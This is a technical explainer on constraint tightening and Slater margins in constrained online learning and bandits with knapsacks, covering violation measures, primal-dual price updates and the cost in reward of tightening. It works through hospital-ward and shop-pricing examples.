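# Constraint tightening with a Slater margin: bounded and zero violation in constrained online learning

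## Learning under a cumulative limit

Constraint tightening is a technique in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner makes a sequence of decisions and improves as it sees the results. It applies when the total cost of these decisions is limited and the learner starts out knowing neither the costs nor the rewards of its actions. In each of T rounds, where T is called the horizon, the learner picks an action, collects a reward and incurs a cost. It tries to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost per round at or below a set limit.

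Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021) tried such a learner on hospital data in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*. (In a bandit problem, the learner sees the reward only for the action it took.) Patients arrive one at a time, each with an age, a gender and a medical history, and the learner sends each to one of six wards. It earns a reward if the patient does not come back within 30 days of discharge, and it has to find out which wards suit which patients. Two of the wards can each take at most 20 percent of all patients, and the other four can each take at most 17.5 percent.

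Suppose a hospital has two wards. A patient avoids readmission with probability 0.9 in ward A and 0.7 in ward B, but ward A has room for at most half of all patients. The hospital does best by splitting patients evenly between the wards, which gives an average probability of 0.8.

Papers in this field write every limit in the form g ≤ 0, where g is what an action uses minus what the limit allows. For ward A, g is +0.5 in a round when it receives a patient (one place used, half a place allowed) and −0.5 in a round when it does not. A hospital with six capacity limits has six such functions.

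Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, introduced the version of online convex optimization in which the limit has to hold only in the long run. (In online convex optimization, the actions are points in a convex set, and a loss replaces the reward.) They wanted to reduce computing time. The standard method moves any point that falls outside the allowed set back to the nearest allowed point, which for a complicated set means solving an optimization problem in every round. Mahdavi and his coauthors dropped this step and required only that the values of g add up to zero or less by the end.

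### Regret

Regret is the reward of the best policy that respects the true constraint, summed over all rounds, minus the reward the learner collected. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may choose at random. If x* is the best allowed policy, xₜ the learner's choice in round t and r the reward, then

Regret = Σₜ [ r(x*) − r(xₜ) ].

Regret can be negative when the learner violates the constraint. A hospital that sends every patient to ward A gets a reward of 0.9 per patient, which is 0.1 more per round than the even split, but it fills the ward to twice its capacity. A regret bound therefore means little without a bound on the violation.

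Both bounds are usually stated in O-notation. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) writes f = O(h) if f is at most C times h everywhere for some constant C. Regret of O(√T) is therefore at most a constant times √T. Over 10,000 rounds √T is 100, or a hundredth per round, and over a million rounds it is 1,000, or a thousandth per round. If a total grows more slowly than T (a "sublinear" total), its average per round shrinks to zero. O(1) stands for a constant that does not grow with T, and a tilde over the O means that logarithmic factors are left out. The usual target for regret is √T, because no learner can beat that rate in the worst case, even without a limit.

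What counts as "the best allowed policy" depends on where the constraints come from. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) separates two settings. If each round's constraint is a random draw from a fixed distribution, the benchmark policy has to satisfy it only in expectation. If an adversary chooses the constraints, the benchmark has to satisfy every one of them. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that no learner can keep both regret and violation sublinear against an adversary if this requirement is relaxed so that the benchmark has to meet the limit only in total.

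### Three ways to count violation

Cumulative violation is the sum Σₜ g(xₜ), in which rounds under the limit offset rounds over it. Positive-part violation, which papers also call strong or hard violation, sums only the overshoots, Σₜ max{0, g(xₜ)}. A per-round constraint requires g(xₜ) ≤ 0 in every round, so the relevant measure is the largest overshoot in any round.

If g is −1, +1, −1, +1 over four rounds, the cumulative violation is 0, the positive-part violation is 2, and the largest violation in any round is 1. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, extends this pattern to T rounds, where the cumulative violation is still 0 but the positive-part violation is T/2.

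Whether this is a problem depends on what the constraint limits. A ward that admits every second patient produces the same pattern at half the size. Its positive-part violation is T/4, yet it runs exactly at capacity and nobody has cause to complain. The pattern is a problem for a drone that leaves its track on every second flight, because the flights that stay on track don't make up for the others. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that a learner can alternate between overly cautious and unsafe policies and still have zero regret and zero cumulative violation. This is usually called "error cancellations", a term found in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next.)

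A bound on the sum of the positive parts implies the same bound on the total violation, but not the reverse. The positive-part violation is zero exactly when every round satisfies the constraint, while a sublinear bound still allows some rounds to exceed the limit.

Unlike the other two constraints, the per-round constraint requires the learner to know something about which actions are safe before the first round. In a small example from Sridharan and Yoo, the constraint function is an unknown linear function of the action, and the learner knows only that the zero vector is safe. Every linear function is zero there, so playing the zero vector reveals nothing about the constraint, and the learner can never establish that another action is safe.

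The final sum also doesn't show when overspending occurs. The values −1, −1, +1, +1 add up to zero, as the alternating values do, but they contain two overspends in a row. Aggarwal therefore uses the largest net overspend over any stretch of consecutive rounds, which is 2 here and 1 for the alternating sequence. This equals the smallest battery capacity that would cover the overspending if the battery starts full and recharges when the learner underspends. Terminology also varies, and several papers use "cumulative constraint violation" for the sum of the positive parts.

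### Room to spare

Slater's condition holds if some policy stays below every limit by at least a positive amount δ, called the Slater margin, so that g ≤ −δ for every constraint. Such a policy is strictly feasible but may be poor in other respects. In the two-ward hospital, sending everybody to ward B gives g = −0.5 in every round, so δ = 0.5, but it earns less than the even split.

The six wards illustrate Slater's condition. Their capacities add up to 110 percent of the patients, so the splits that respect all six capacities form a region with an interior. From a split near the middle, the hospital can shift a few patients from any ward to any other without exceeding a limit. The margin is largest when each ward has a sixth of the spare 10 percent, which makes δ about 0.017 if capacity is the only constraint. If the capacities add up to exactly 100 percent, the region shrinks to a single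 point, the split that fills every ward, and moving any patients to another ward exceeds its limit. Slater's condition then fails because a policy that satisfies the constraints still exists, but none satisfies them with a positive margin.

The condition does not require any single action to be safe. Each of the six wards is allowed at most a fifth of a patient per round, so sending a patient to any of them exceeds that ward's limit for the round. Only a mixture of actions keeps all six averages within their limits. Liu and colleagues make this point against methods that must start from a known safe action, because a safe action guarantees a Slater margin but the margin can exist without one.

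### A price on cost

The Lagrangian is a device from optimization that replaces a limit with a price. For a policy x and a price λ ≥ 0 it is

L(x, λ) = r(x) − λ·g(x),

the reward minus the priced cost. The price λ is the dual variable, or Lagrange multiplier. In the two-ward hospital ward A is worth 0.9 − 0.5λ and ward B is worth 0.7 + 0.5λ. The two are equal at λ = 0.2. At any lower price a learner that maximizes L sends everybody to A, and at any higher price everybody to B. At 0.2 it is indifferent, and the even split is among its best choices.

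Slater's condition puts a ceiling on the right price λ*. At that price no policy can have a higher Lagrangian than the best allowed policy, whose Lagrangian is just its reward r*. A strictly feasible policy with reward r° has a Lagrangian of at least r° + λ*δ. Hence r° + λ*δ ≤ r*, or

λ* ≤ (r* − r°)/δ.

For the two wards, this gives an upper bound of (0.8 − 0.7)/0.5 = 0.2, which happens to equal the Lagrange multiplier exactly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is at most 1/δ. For the six wards, whose margin is small, the bound on the sum of the multipliers is 60. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) notes that the factor 1/δ in many regret bounds comes from this bound on the multipliers.

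A learner that does not know the rewards and costs does not know λ* either. It cannot just guess a price and stick to it: Mahdavi and colleagues proved that for any fixed penalty weight there are losses and a constraint on which gradient descent ends up with either regret or violation proportional to T. So the price has to move. A primal-dual learner picks actions by reward minus priced cost and updates the price as it goes:

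xₜ = the action with the highest estimated r(x) − λₜ·g(x)

λₜ₊₁ = max{0, λₜ + η·g(xₜ)}

The step size η sets how fast the price changes. The price rises with overspending and falls with underspending, but never below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation". Most of the algorithms in this literature are variants of these two lines. Some move the policy gradually toward the best action instead of switching to it immediately. Liu and colleagues keep an unscaled tally of overspending, called a virtual queue, and divide it by a growing number to get the price.

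### Why the learner overshoots

Suppose the rule assigns 10,000 patients to the two wards with η = 0.01, and the learner is given all the probabilities, so there are no estimation errors. The price starts at zero and rises by 0.005 with each patient sent to ward A. The learner has no reason to use ward B until the price reaches 0.2, so the first 40 patients all go to A, 20 more than its share. After that, the learner alternates between the wards and the price stays near 0.2. Later assignments never offset the extra 20 patients, so ward A finishes with 5,020.

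The surplus is no accident of the numbers. Each update adds at least η·g(xₜ) to the price, so summing over all rounds gives

Σₜ g(xₜ) ≤ (final price)/η.

In the example, this is 0.2/0.01 = 20. The price deters overspending only once it is high, and only overspending raises it.

A larger η would shorten the climb but loosen the guarantee on reward. Suppose again that the learner knows r and g, and that g lies between −1 and 1. Since xₜ has the highest Lagrangian at the current price, and g(x*) ≤ 0, the regret in round t is at most −λₜ·g(xₜ). Squaring the price update and summing over the rounds shows that total regret is at most ηT/2. Violation is at most the final price divided by η, and a step size of 1/√T keeps both regret and violation at the order of √T. With a million patients, a hundred times as many as before, η would be 0.001 and ward A would end up 200 over its share, which is ten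 times the earlier surplus.

The remaining step is to show that the price stays bounded when the learner does not know δ. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a learner that sees each round's rewards and costs before it acts. With M constraints, the sum of the prices stays below 14M/δ with high probability. Dividing this bound by the step size, of order 1/√T up to a logarithmic factor, gives the paper's violation bound of about M²√T/δ.

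The surplus of 20 patients in ward A raises the expected number of avoided readmissions to 8,004, against 8,000 for the best allowed policy, so regret is −4. The gain of 4 is the multiplier λ* = 0.2 times the surplus. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* gives the general result that a policy can beat the benchmark only in rounds where it exceeds the budget, and by no more than λ* times the excess.

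Deep reinforcement learning adds a second source of overshoot, because the policy takes time to respond to the multiplier. The multiplier keeps rising while the policy adjusts, ends up too high, and then takes just as long to come down. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) identifies the multiplier update as integral control, which reacts to accumulated past error, and treats overshoot and oscillation as inherent in it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the same cycle to the lag between the policy's behaviour and the multiplier.

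Aggarwal proved that if the learner sees constraint values only through noise and knows no strictly feasible action, then any method with O(√T) regret has, in the worst case, a cumulative violation of at least the order of √(T log T). Yu and colleagues get down to roughly that level, O(√T log T), without Slater's condition.

If a strictly feasible policy exists, tightening can reduce the violation further. The learner runs the same two-line algorithm but replaces the limit g(x) ≤ 0 with the stricter g(x) + ε ≤ 0. It still exceeds the stricter limit, but if the total excess over T rounds is at most εT, the total of g(x) is at most zero. For some policy to meet the stricter limit with room left over, ε must be smaller than δ. Tightening also reduces the reward somewhat.

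## The first use of tightening and what it costs (2012)

Mahdavi and colleagues introduced tightening to online convex optimization in a paper submitted in August 2011 and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in September 2012. The constraint functions are fixed and given to the learner at the start, so only the losses are unknown. In each round the learner picks a point xₜ, then receives a convex loss function fₜ, which an adversary may have chosen, and incurs the loss fₜ(xₜ). Because this setting uses losses instead of rewards, regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed allowed point.

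The constraint is therefore a computing problem here, not a learning problem. Online gradient descent, which Martin Zinkevich introduced in 2003, takes a step against the gradient of the latest loss and then moves back to the nearest allowed point (a projection). Projecting onto a ball only requires shortening vectors that are too long, but projecting onto the set of matrices with no negative eigenvalues requires a full eigendecomposition each time. *A Richer Theory of Convex Constrained Optimization with Reduced Projections* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2016) reports timings for a problem of this second kind, learning a measure of distance between data points. Running 8,000 gradient steps took 57 hours with a projection after every step and 1.6 hours with a single projection at the end.

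Mahdavi and colleagues projected only onto a large ball that contains the allowed set, a projection that is easy to compute. One use they had in mind for a limit that holds only in total was batch learning, where only the average of all the points matters. A convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values, so if the constraint values sum to at most zero, the average point lies in the allowed set even when some rounds went over the limit.

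One method already achieved √T regret with no violation and no projections. It adds to the loss a barrier term, which grows without bound near the edge of the allowed set. But the method uses matrices of second derivatives, which require a lot of computation in high dimensions, and many sets have no known convenient barrier.

### Why a fixed penalty fails

A simpler idea is to add a penalty to each loss and run ordinary gradient descent on

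fₜ(x) + c·max{0, g(x)}

with a weight c that never changes. The counterexample of Mahdavi and colleagues works in one dimension. Let the loss be x in every round and let the constraint be x ≥ 1, so that g(x) = 1 − x. Below 1, the loss has slope 1 and the penalty has slope −c. With c = 0.5 the sum still slopes upward, so a learner that starts below 1 moves left, away from the allowed region, until it reaches the edge of the ball. It stays there, and the violation grows in proportion to T. A weight of 10 would cure this case but would fail in the same way if the loss were 20x. Whatever weight the learner fixes in advance, some steeper loss defeats it.

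That is enough to prove their Theorem 1. The published proof uses a separate argument for weights above 1, which is doubtful because it treats max{0, g} as differentiable at the boundary, where the function has a kink. Because of this kink, any weight above the Lagrange multiplier gives the penalized problem the same solution as the constrained one. In the example, the multiplier is 1, and gradient descent with c = 2 settles around the constrained solution, x = 1.

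A fixed penalty can therefore work if the learner knows how steep the losses can get. Yang and colleagues show this for a single, fixed loss. If its slope is at most G and the constraint's slope at the boundary is at least ρ, any weight above G/ρ is enough, provided that the method projects once at the end. For changing losses, *Penalised FTRL With Time-Varying Constraints* (2022) proves √T bounds on both regret and violation with a large enough fixed penalty, under further conditions on the constraints. (FTRL stands for "follow the regularized leader", a method that picks the point with the lowest total past loss plus a stabilizing term.)

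### A moving price and T^(3/4) violation

Mahdavi and colleagues let the price move instead. For one constraint their updates are

xₜ₊₁ = the point of the ball nearest to xₜ − η(∇fₜ(xₜ) + λₜ∇g(xₜ))

λₜ₊₁ = max{0, λₜ + η(g(xₜ) − θηλₜ)}

This is the primal-dual learner described earlier, with two changes. The learner takes a gradient step instead of jumping to the best action, and the multiplier loses a small fraction θη² of its value in every round. This decay keeps the multiplier from growing very large, which would make the steps in x large and erratic. The step size η is of order 1/√T, so the learner has to know T in advance.

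Let V be the cumulative violation, or zero if the total is negative. Adding up the effect of both updates over all rounds gives an inequality of the form

Regret + V²/(C√T) ≤ a√T,

where a and C are constants that depend on the slopes of the functions, the size of the ball and the number of constraints. The term with V² is never negative, so regret is at most a√T.

Bounding the violation is harder because regret can be negative. If the learner beats the benchmark by a wide margin, the inequality leaves room for a large V. Mahdavi and his coauthors allow for the worst case, in which the learner does better than the benchmark by some constant F in every round and regret is −FT. Then

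V² ≤ C√T·(FT + a√T),

and V is of order T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, ten times as much as √T.

This bound is pessimistic. If regret is zero or positive, the same inequality limits V to order √T. The same is true if the loss never changes and a strictly feasible point exists, because the learner can then beat the benchmark by at most λ*V, and a quadratic inequality in V with that term still limits V to order √T. This argument fails against an adversary, because when losses change from round to round, a lucky learner can beat the best fixed point by a lot without violating any constraint.

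In *Efficient Constrained Regret Minimization*, Mahdavi, Yang and Jin (2012) reached the same rates, √T and T^(3/4), for a learner that chooses among finitely many actions and gets only noisy observations of the constraint. They considered estimating the constraint in the first rounds and then treating the estimate as the true constraint, but an action that satisfies the estimate may still violate the true constraint.

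Mahdavi and colleagues give a second algorithm for linear constraints, based on mirror prox. In each round, it takes a provisional step using only the constraints and plays the resulting point. After seeing the loss, it makes the real update from its position before the provisional step. Regret and violation are both of order T^(2/3), which is about 464 for 10,000 rounds.

### Tightening the constraint

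To remove the violation altogether, they first merge all constraints into one by taking the largest, g(x) = maxᵢ gᵢ(x). If the total of g is at most zero, so is the total of every gᵢ. Then they replace g(x) ≤ 0 with

g(x) + γ ≤ 0,

where γ is their symbol for the tightening ε, and run the first algorithm on the new constraint.

The violation bound now applies to g + γ. For large enough T it reads

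Σₜ (g(xₜ) + γ) ≤ bT^(3/4),

with a constant b. The γ appears T times in the sum, so moving it to the other side gives

Σₜ g(xₜ) ≤ bT^(3/4) − γT.

With γ = bT^(−1/4), the right-hand side is zero. The method is deterministic, so the violation is certain to be zero, but only at the end of round T. The learner may exceed the stricter limit in many rounds and the true limit in some.

The regret bound of a√T also applies to the new problem, so it compares the learner with x_γ, the best point under the stricter limit. The best point under the true limit, x*, may have a lower loss. Their Theorem 7 bounds the difference, summed over all rounds, by

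(G/σ)γT,

which is (bG/σ)T^(3/4) for the chosen γ. Total regret is then at most a√T + (bG/σ)T^(3/4), so it is of order T^(3/4) instead of √T. The same steps with the mirror prox algorithm and γ of order T^(−1/3) give zero violation and regret of order T^(2/3).

G is an upper bound on the slope of the losses, and σ is a lower bound on the length of the gradient of g along the new boundary, where g = −γ. Since g changes by at least σ per unit of distance there, x* is at most γ/σ away from a point that meets the stricter limit. Moving that far raises the loss by at most Gγ/σ per round.

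### A slope instead of a margin

The assumption about σ concerns how steeply g falls at the boundary. It differs from Slater's condition, but the two are closely related for convex functions on a bounded set. Suppose g is −γ at a point on the boundary and −δ at some other point. The two points are at most 2R apart, where R is the radius of the ball, so the slope at the boundary must be at least (δ − γ)/2R. A Slater margin larger than γ therefore supplies a value for σ. Conversely, the argument requires x_γ to exist, so some point must satisfy g ≤ −γ, which is Slater's condition with margin γ.

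Later work in optimization uses both links. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) mixes a strictly feasible point with a point that breaks the limit to show that the distance to the allowed set is at most the violation times a constant. The constant is a distance divided by the margin. *Randomized Feasibility Methods for Constrained Optimization with Adaptive Step Sizes* (2026) notes that a strong form of the gradient condition implies that a strictly feasible point exists.

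The slope σ can be easier to compute than the margin. Yang and colleagues show that σ is at least 1/√d for d × d matrices that are required to have no negative eigenvalues. For 100 × 100 matrices, σ is therefore at least 0.1, so tightening by γ raises the loss by at most 10Gγ per round.

The simplified test that Mahdavi and colleagues give for linear constraints is too strict. It requires that no weighted average of the constraints' gradients is zero. The interval from −1 to 1 fails this test because its two constraints have gradients 1 and −1, which average to zero. Yet the original assumption holds, since the midpoint has a margin of 1 and the gradient at each end has size 1.

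### What a stricter limit costs

The loss from tightening can also be bounded with the Slater margin alone. Let r* be the reward per round of the best policy under the true limit, and r*(ε) the reward per round of the best policy when the limit is stricter by ε. Suppose some strictly feasible policy has margin δ and reward r°. Then for every ε up to δ,

r* − r*(ε) ≤ (ε/δ)(r* − r°).

One proof mixes two policies. Zhou and Ji (2022), in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*, use it for bandits whose reward and cost are unknown smooth functions of the action. Follow the best policy with probability 1 − ε/δ and the strictly feasible one with probability ε/δ. The expected value of g is then at most

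(1 − ε/δ)·0 + (ε/δ)·(−δ) = −ε,

so the mixture meets the stricter limit. Its reward is lower than r* by exactly (ε/δ)(r* − r°), and the best policy under the stricter limit does at least as well. In online convex optimization the learner mixes points instead of policies, and convexity ensures that neither the loss nor the constraint value is higher than the same calculation gives.

The other proof uses the multiplier λ_ε of the tightened problem. At that price, no policy has a higher value of r(x) − λ_ε(g(x) + ε) than r*(ε). This includes the best policy under the true limit, for which g(x*) ≤ 0, so

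r* − r*(ε) ≤ λ_ε·ε.

Applying the same argument to the original problem, with its multiplier λ* and the best policy under the stricter limit, gives a bound from below:

λ*·ε ≤ r* − r*(ε) ≤ λ_ε·ε.

As ε shrinks, the two ends of the range converge, so the multiplier λ* is the exact rate at which a slight tightening reduces the reward. If the original problem has several multipliers, λ* is the largest. If the best policy already stays below the true limit, the multiplier is zero and a slight tightening does not reduce the reward.

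The second proof gives Theorem 7 of Mahdavi and colleagues when GT/σ is used to bound the multiplier for the total loss. Slater's condition gives another bound. The tightened problem has margin δ − ε, so λ_ε is at most (r*(ε) − r°)/(δ − ε). Substituting this into the inequality and rearranging gives (ε/δ)(r* − r°), the same bound as the mixing proof. The mixing bound is therefore the multiplier bound when the only information about the multiplier is what the margin implies.

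### An example with two actions

Suppose a risky action has reward 1 and cost 0.9, a safe action has reward 0.2 and cost 0.1, and the average cost may not exceed 0.5. The best policy plays each action half the time and earns 0.6 per round, or 6,000 over 10,000 rounds. Always playing the safe action leaves a margin of δ = 0.4.

If the base learner, the algorithm before tightening, has a total violation of at most 2√T = 200 over 10,000 rounds, then ε must be 200/10,000 = 0.02 to cancel it. This lowers the limit to 0.48. The best policy under the stricter limit plays the risky action 47.5 percent of the time and earns 0.58 per round. Tightening therefore reduces the total reward by 200, from 6,000 under the original limit to 5,800.

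If the violation is as high as T^(3/4) = 1,000, ε has to be 0.1. The limit then falls to 0.4, the share of the risky action to 37.5 percent, and the reward to 0.5 per round. Tightening now reduces the total reward by 1,000 units, or one sixth.

The cost in reward equals the violation in both cases because the multiplier is exactly 1: moving from the safe to the risky action adds 0.8 to the cost and 0.8 to the reward. The mixing bound has the same value here, since (0.6 − 0.2)/0.4 = 1. Over a longer horizon the relative cost falls, but slowly if the base learner has a poor rate:

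| Violation bound | Reward lost over 10,000 rounds | Reward lost over 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2√T | 200 (3.3%) | 2,000 (0.3%) |
| T^(2/3) | 464 (7.7%) | 10,000 (1.7%) |
| T^(3/4) | 1,000 (16.7%) | 31,623 (5.3%) |

These amounts measure how far the benchmark falls, but the learner's loss depends on how much it overspends. In this example each action's reward is its cost plus 0.1, so over 10,000 rounds the total reward is the total cost plus 1,000. Without tightening, a learner that overspends by the full 200 has a cost of 5,200 and earns 6,200. With ε = 0.02 and the same overspending against the stricter limit, its cost is exactly 5,000 and it earns 6,000, as much as the best allowed policy. It gives up only the 200 in reward that it gained by breaking the limit. But a learner that overspends the stricter limit by just 50 has a cost of 4,850 and earns 5,850, because it leaves 150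 units of its budget unused. A loose violation bound therefore reduces reward by making the learner tighten more than it needs to. If it tightens by 0.1 to guard against a violation of 1,000 but overspends by only 100, it earns 900 less than the best allowed policy.

Adding a third action with reward 0.9 and cost 0.4 shows how far the mixing bound can be from the actual loss in reward. The best policy now plays this action 80 percent of the time and the risky action 20 percent of the time, for a reward of 0.92 per round. Near the limit, reducing cost by 0.5 lowers reward by only 0.1, so the multiplier is 0.2, and tightening by 0.02 lowers total reward by 40 over 10,000 rounds. The mixing bound with the safe action, whose margin is 0.4, gives a loss of 360. A bound that uses only 1/δ and assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 gives 500.

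However, the mixing proof works with any strictly feasible policy, and the one with the largest margin doesn't always give the tightest bound. The third action has a margin of only 0.1, but its reward is close to the optimum. Using it gives a bound of (0.02/0.1)·(0.92 − 0.9) per round, or 40 in total, which equals the actual loss. Once ε exceeds 0.1, the third action no longer meets the stricter limit on its own, so the learner has to mix in the safe action, and each further unit of tightening lowers the reward by about 2.3 units.

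### Choosing ε

If the base learner's regret is at most R(T) and its violation at most V(T), the rule is to set

ε = V(T)/T.

The cumulative violation is then at most zero, and regret is at most

R(T) + V(T)·(r* − r°)/δ.

Tightening achieves zero violation by adding a term to the regret bound of the same order as the original violation bound. If the original violation bound holds only in expectation or with high probability, so does zero violation.

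Both bounds must hold for the tightened problem, whose margin is δ − ε. Many violation bounds get worse as the margin shrinks, so Zhou and Ji require ε ≤ δ/2, which preserves at least half the original margin. This requirement sets a minimum horizon. In the two-action example, where half the margin is 0.2, a violation of 2√T requires at least 100 rounds and a violation of T^(3/4) requires at least 625. For the six hospital wards, where the full margin is about 0.017, the same two rates would require at least 57,600 patients and about 207 million patients. The reward lost to tightening is also multiplied by 1/δ, so tightening can use up most of the reward when the margin is small enough.

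The rule also changes which base learner is best. Yu and Neely (2016), in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*, describe an extension by Jenatton and coauthors in which the user picks a number β between 0 and 1. Regret is of order T^β or T^(1−β), whichever is larger, and violation is of order T^(1−β/2). A user who cares mainly about regret would pick β = 1/2, which gives √T regret and T^(3/4) violation. Tightening adds regret of the same order as the original violation, so regret rises to T^(3/4). With β = 2/3, regret and violation are both of order T^(2/3) before tightening, and regret remains of that order afterwards.

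Mahdavi and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could keep √T regret and have a violation below T^(3/4). Yu and Neely showed that it could, with a violation that does not grow with T if a strictly feasible point exists. By the rule above, removing a constant violation reduces the reward by only a constant amount.

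## Shrinking the budget in bandits with knapsacks (from 2013)

A shop has 5,000 units of a product and expects 10,000 customers, who arrive one at a time. It quotes each customer a price, sees only whether that customer buys, and closes when the stock is gone. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced a general model for such problems. The model also covers advertisers with a fixed budget and medical trials with a limited supply of materials. In each round, the learner picks one of m actions, which brings a random reward and uses up a random amount of each of d resources, all between 0 and 1. Play stops after T rounds, or as soon as the learner's total use of any resource exceeds the budget B.

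The learner can therefore violate a budget by at most one unit, in the round that ends play. Overspending ends play early, so the learner loses the reward from the remaining rounds, and this loss shows up only in the regret. Regret is measured against OPT, the expected total reward of the best policy that knows all the distributions.

A regret of √T can be worthless here. If the shop has 50 units and charges at most 1 for each, it can't earn more than 50, while √T is 100. Badanidiyuru and his coauthors therefore state their bounds in terms of B and OPT. Mixing actions also matters more than in the two-ward hospital. Suppose there are ten resources and ten actions, and each action earns 1 and uses one unit of its own resource. A learner that sticks to one action earns B, while one that rotates through all ten earns 10B.

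### Planning with less than the full budget

Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, solved this problem with an optimistic learner. For each action, it keeps an estimate of the reward that is probably too high and an estimate of the resource consumption that is probably too low. In each round, it considers the mixtures of actions whose estimated consumption is at most (1 − ε)B/T, picks the one with the highest estimated reward, and draws an action from it.

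The low cost estimates encourage the learner to try actions it knows little about, but they also make it spend more than it plans to. Chance can push spending up further. The learner holds back the fraction ε of the budget to absorb both. (In this section ε is a share of the budget, so the tightening per round is εB/T.) Agrawal and Devanur set

ε = √(γm/B) + log(T)·γm/B, with γ = log(mTd/p),

where p is the failure probability that the user accepts. The proof that play lasts to the end takes three steps:

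1. The planned costs add up to at most (1 − ε)B over T rounds, because every round's plan respects the smaller limit.
2. With high probability, actual spending differs from planned spending by at most εB.
3. Actual spending is therefore at most B. Costs are never negative, so a total that is within the budget after round T was within it in every earlier round too.

The second step is the difficult one. A cost between 0 and 1 with mean c has variance at most c, so the variances sum to at most the total expected cost, which is about B. Random variation therefore shifts the total by about √B rather than √T. Adding the errors in the cost estimates of m actions gives a bound of √(γmB) + γm, and dividing by B gives ε. As in online convex optimization, the total tightening equals the base learner's violation bound.

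The bound on spending does not need the factor log(T) in the formula's second term. Its proof holds only up to a constant factor, which the formula leaves out. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2020) restates the algorithm with an explicit factor of 3 in front of both terms.

By the mixing argument from the previous section, with doing nothing as the strictly feasible policy, the best plan for the smaller budget earns at least (1 − ε)·OPT. Errors in the estimates cost the learner a further √(γm·OPT) + γm, up to constants. If B is at least of order γm, total regret is at most of order

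OPT·√(γm/B) + √(γm·OPT) + γm.

The argument needs an action that does nothing. Agrawal and Devanur's linear program does not list one, although its probabilities must sum to 1. Sankararaman and Slivkins explicitly assume a "null arm" with no reward and no consumption.

Badanidiyuru and colleagues proved that, for any number of actions m, budget B and OPT, every learner has regret of at least the order of OPT·√(m/B) + √(m·OPT) on some problem, or of OPT itself if that is smaller. This lower bound matches the regret above up to logarithmic factors, so a learner can shrink its budget and still achieve the best possible rate up to those factors.

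Shrinking the budget doesn't improve the rate either. A learner that plans with the whole budget and overspends its plan by V units runs out about VT/B rounds early and loses about V·OPT/B in reward. Holding back V units from the start loses at most the same amount. *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2023) restates a theorem by Immorlica and coauthors in which a primal-dual learner plans with the full budget, and its regret is also of order √T when B is proportional to T. When the learner must stop once the budget runs out, shrinking the budget mainly simplifies the proof.

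### A scarce budget is a small margin

With a limit of B/T per round, doing nothing gives g = −B/T. No policy can consume less than zero, so the Slater margin is exactly B/T. The same quantity appears in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025), which tracks the learner's unused allowance. Each skipped round increases that allowance by one round's budget.

The share ε of the budget that Agrawal and Devanur's learner holds back is therefore the tightening, εB/T, divided by the margin, B/T. As B shrinks, the necessary ε grows at least as fast as 1/√B.

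Suppose the shop can charge a customer 1, which 40 percent of customers will pay, or 0.5, which 90 percent will pay, or it can turn the customer away. With 5,000 units for 10,000 customers, it does best by charging 80 percent of customers the higher price and the rest the lower price. It then sells its whole stock and earns 4,100. With 200 units, it should offer the higher price to 500 customers and turn everyone else away, which earns 200.

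For three actions, one resource and a failure probability of 1 percent, γ is about 14.9. Agrawal and Devanur's formula gives ε = 0.18 for the larger stock. For the smaller stock it gives 2.5, so the shop would have to plan on selling fewer than zero units. The formula only works with a stock of about 570 units or more. The lower half of the table leaves out the superfluous log(T):

| | B = 5,000 | B = 200 |
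|---|---|---|
| Slater margin B/T | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Best total reward | 4,100 | 200 |
| Typical chance variation in units sold | 50 (1%) | 14 (7%) |
| ε without the factor log(T) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Units held back | 518 | 139 |
| Reward given up in the plan | 52 (1.3%) | 139 (70%) |

Chance accounts for only 14 of the 139 units in the reserve, and the rest covers estimation errors and conservative bounds in the proof. Sankararaman and Slivkins' version, which has an explicit factor of 3 and a squared logarithm in the second term, holds back 46 percent of the larger stock.

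The shop with 5,000 units loses much less than a fraction ε of its reward. It sells its last units by offering the lower price to customers who might have paid the higher one, so each extra unit adds only 0.1 to its revenue. The shop with 200 units loses a full-price sale for every unit it holds back. Sankararaman and Slivkins write that the shrunken problem is worth (1 − ε) times the original. In general this is a lower bound, and it is exact only in cases like the second, where the shop has enough customers to sell every unit at the full price.

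### Limits of the form "at least"

Now suppose the shop with 5,000 units has promised its supplier to sell at least 3,000. The promise is a covering constraint, and the stock limit is a packing constraint. Turning every customer away is no longer safe, because it leaves the shop 0.3 sales per customer short of its promise. The shop has to sell between 0.3 and 0.5 units per customer. Charging everybody the higher price sells 0.4, so the margin is 0.1, down from 0.5 without the promise. A promise of 4,900 units would leave a margin of 0.005, and a promise of 5,000 would leave none.

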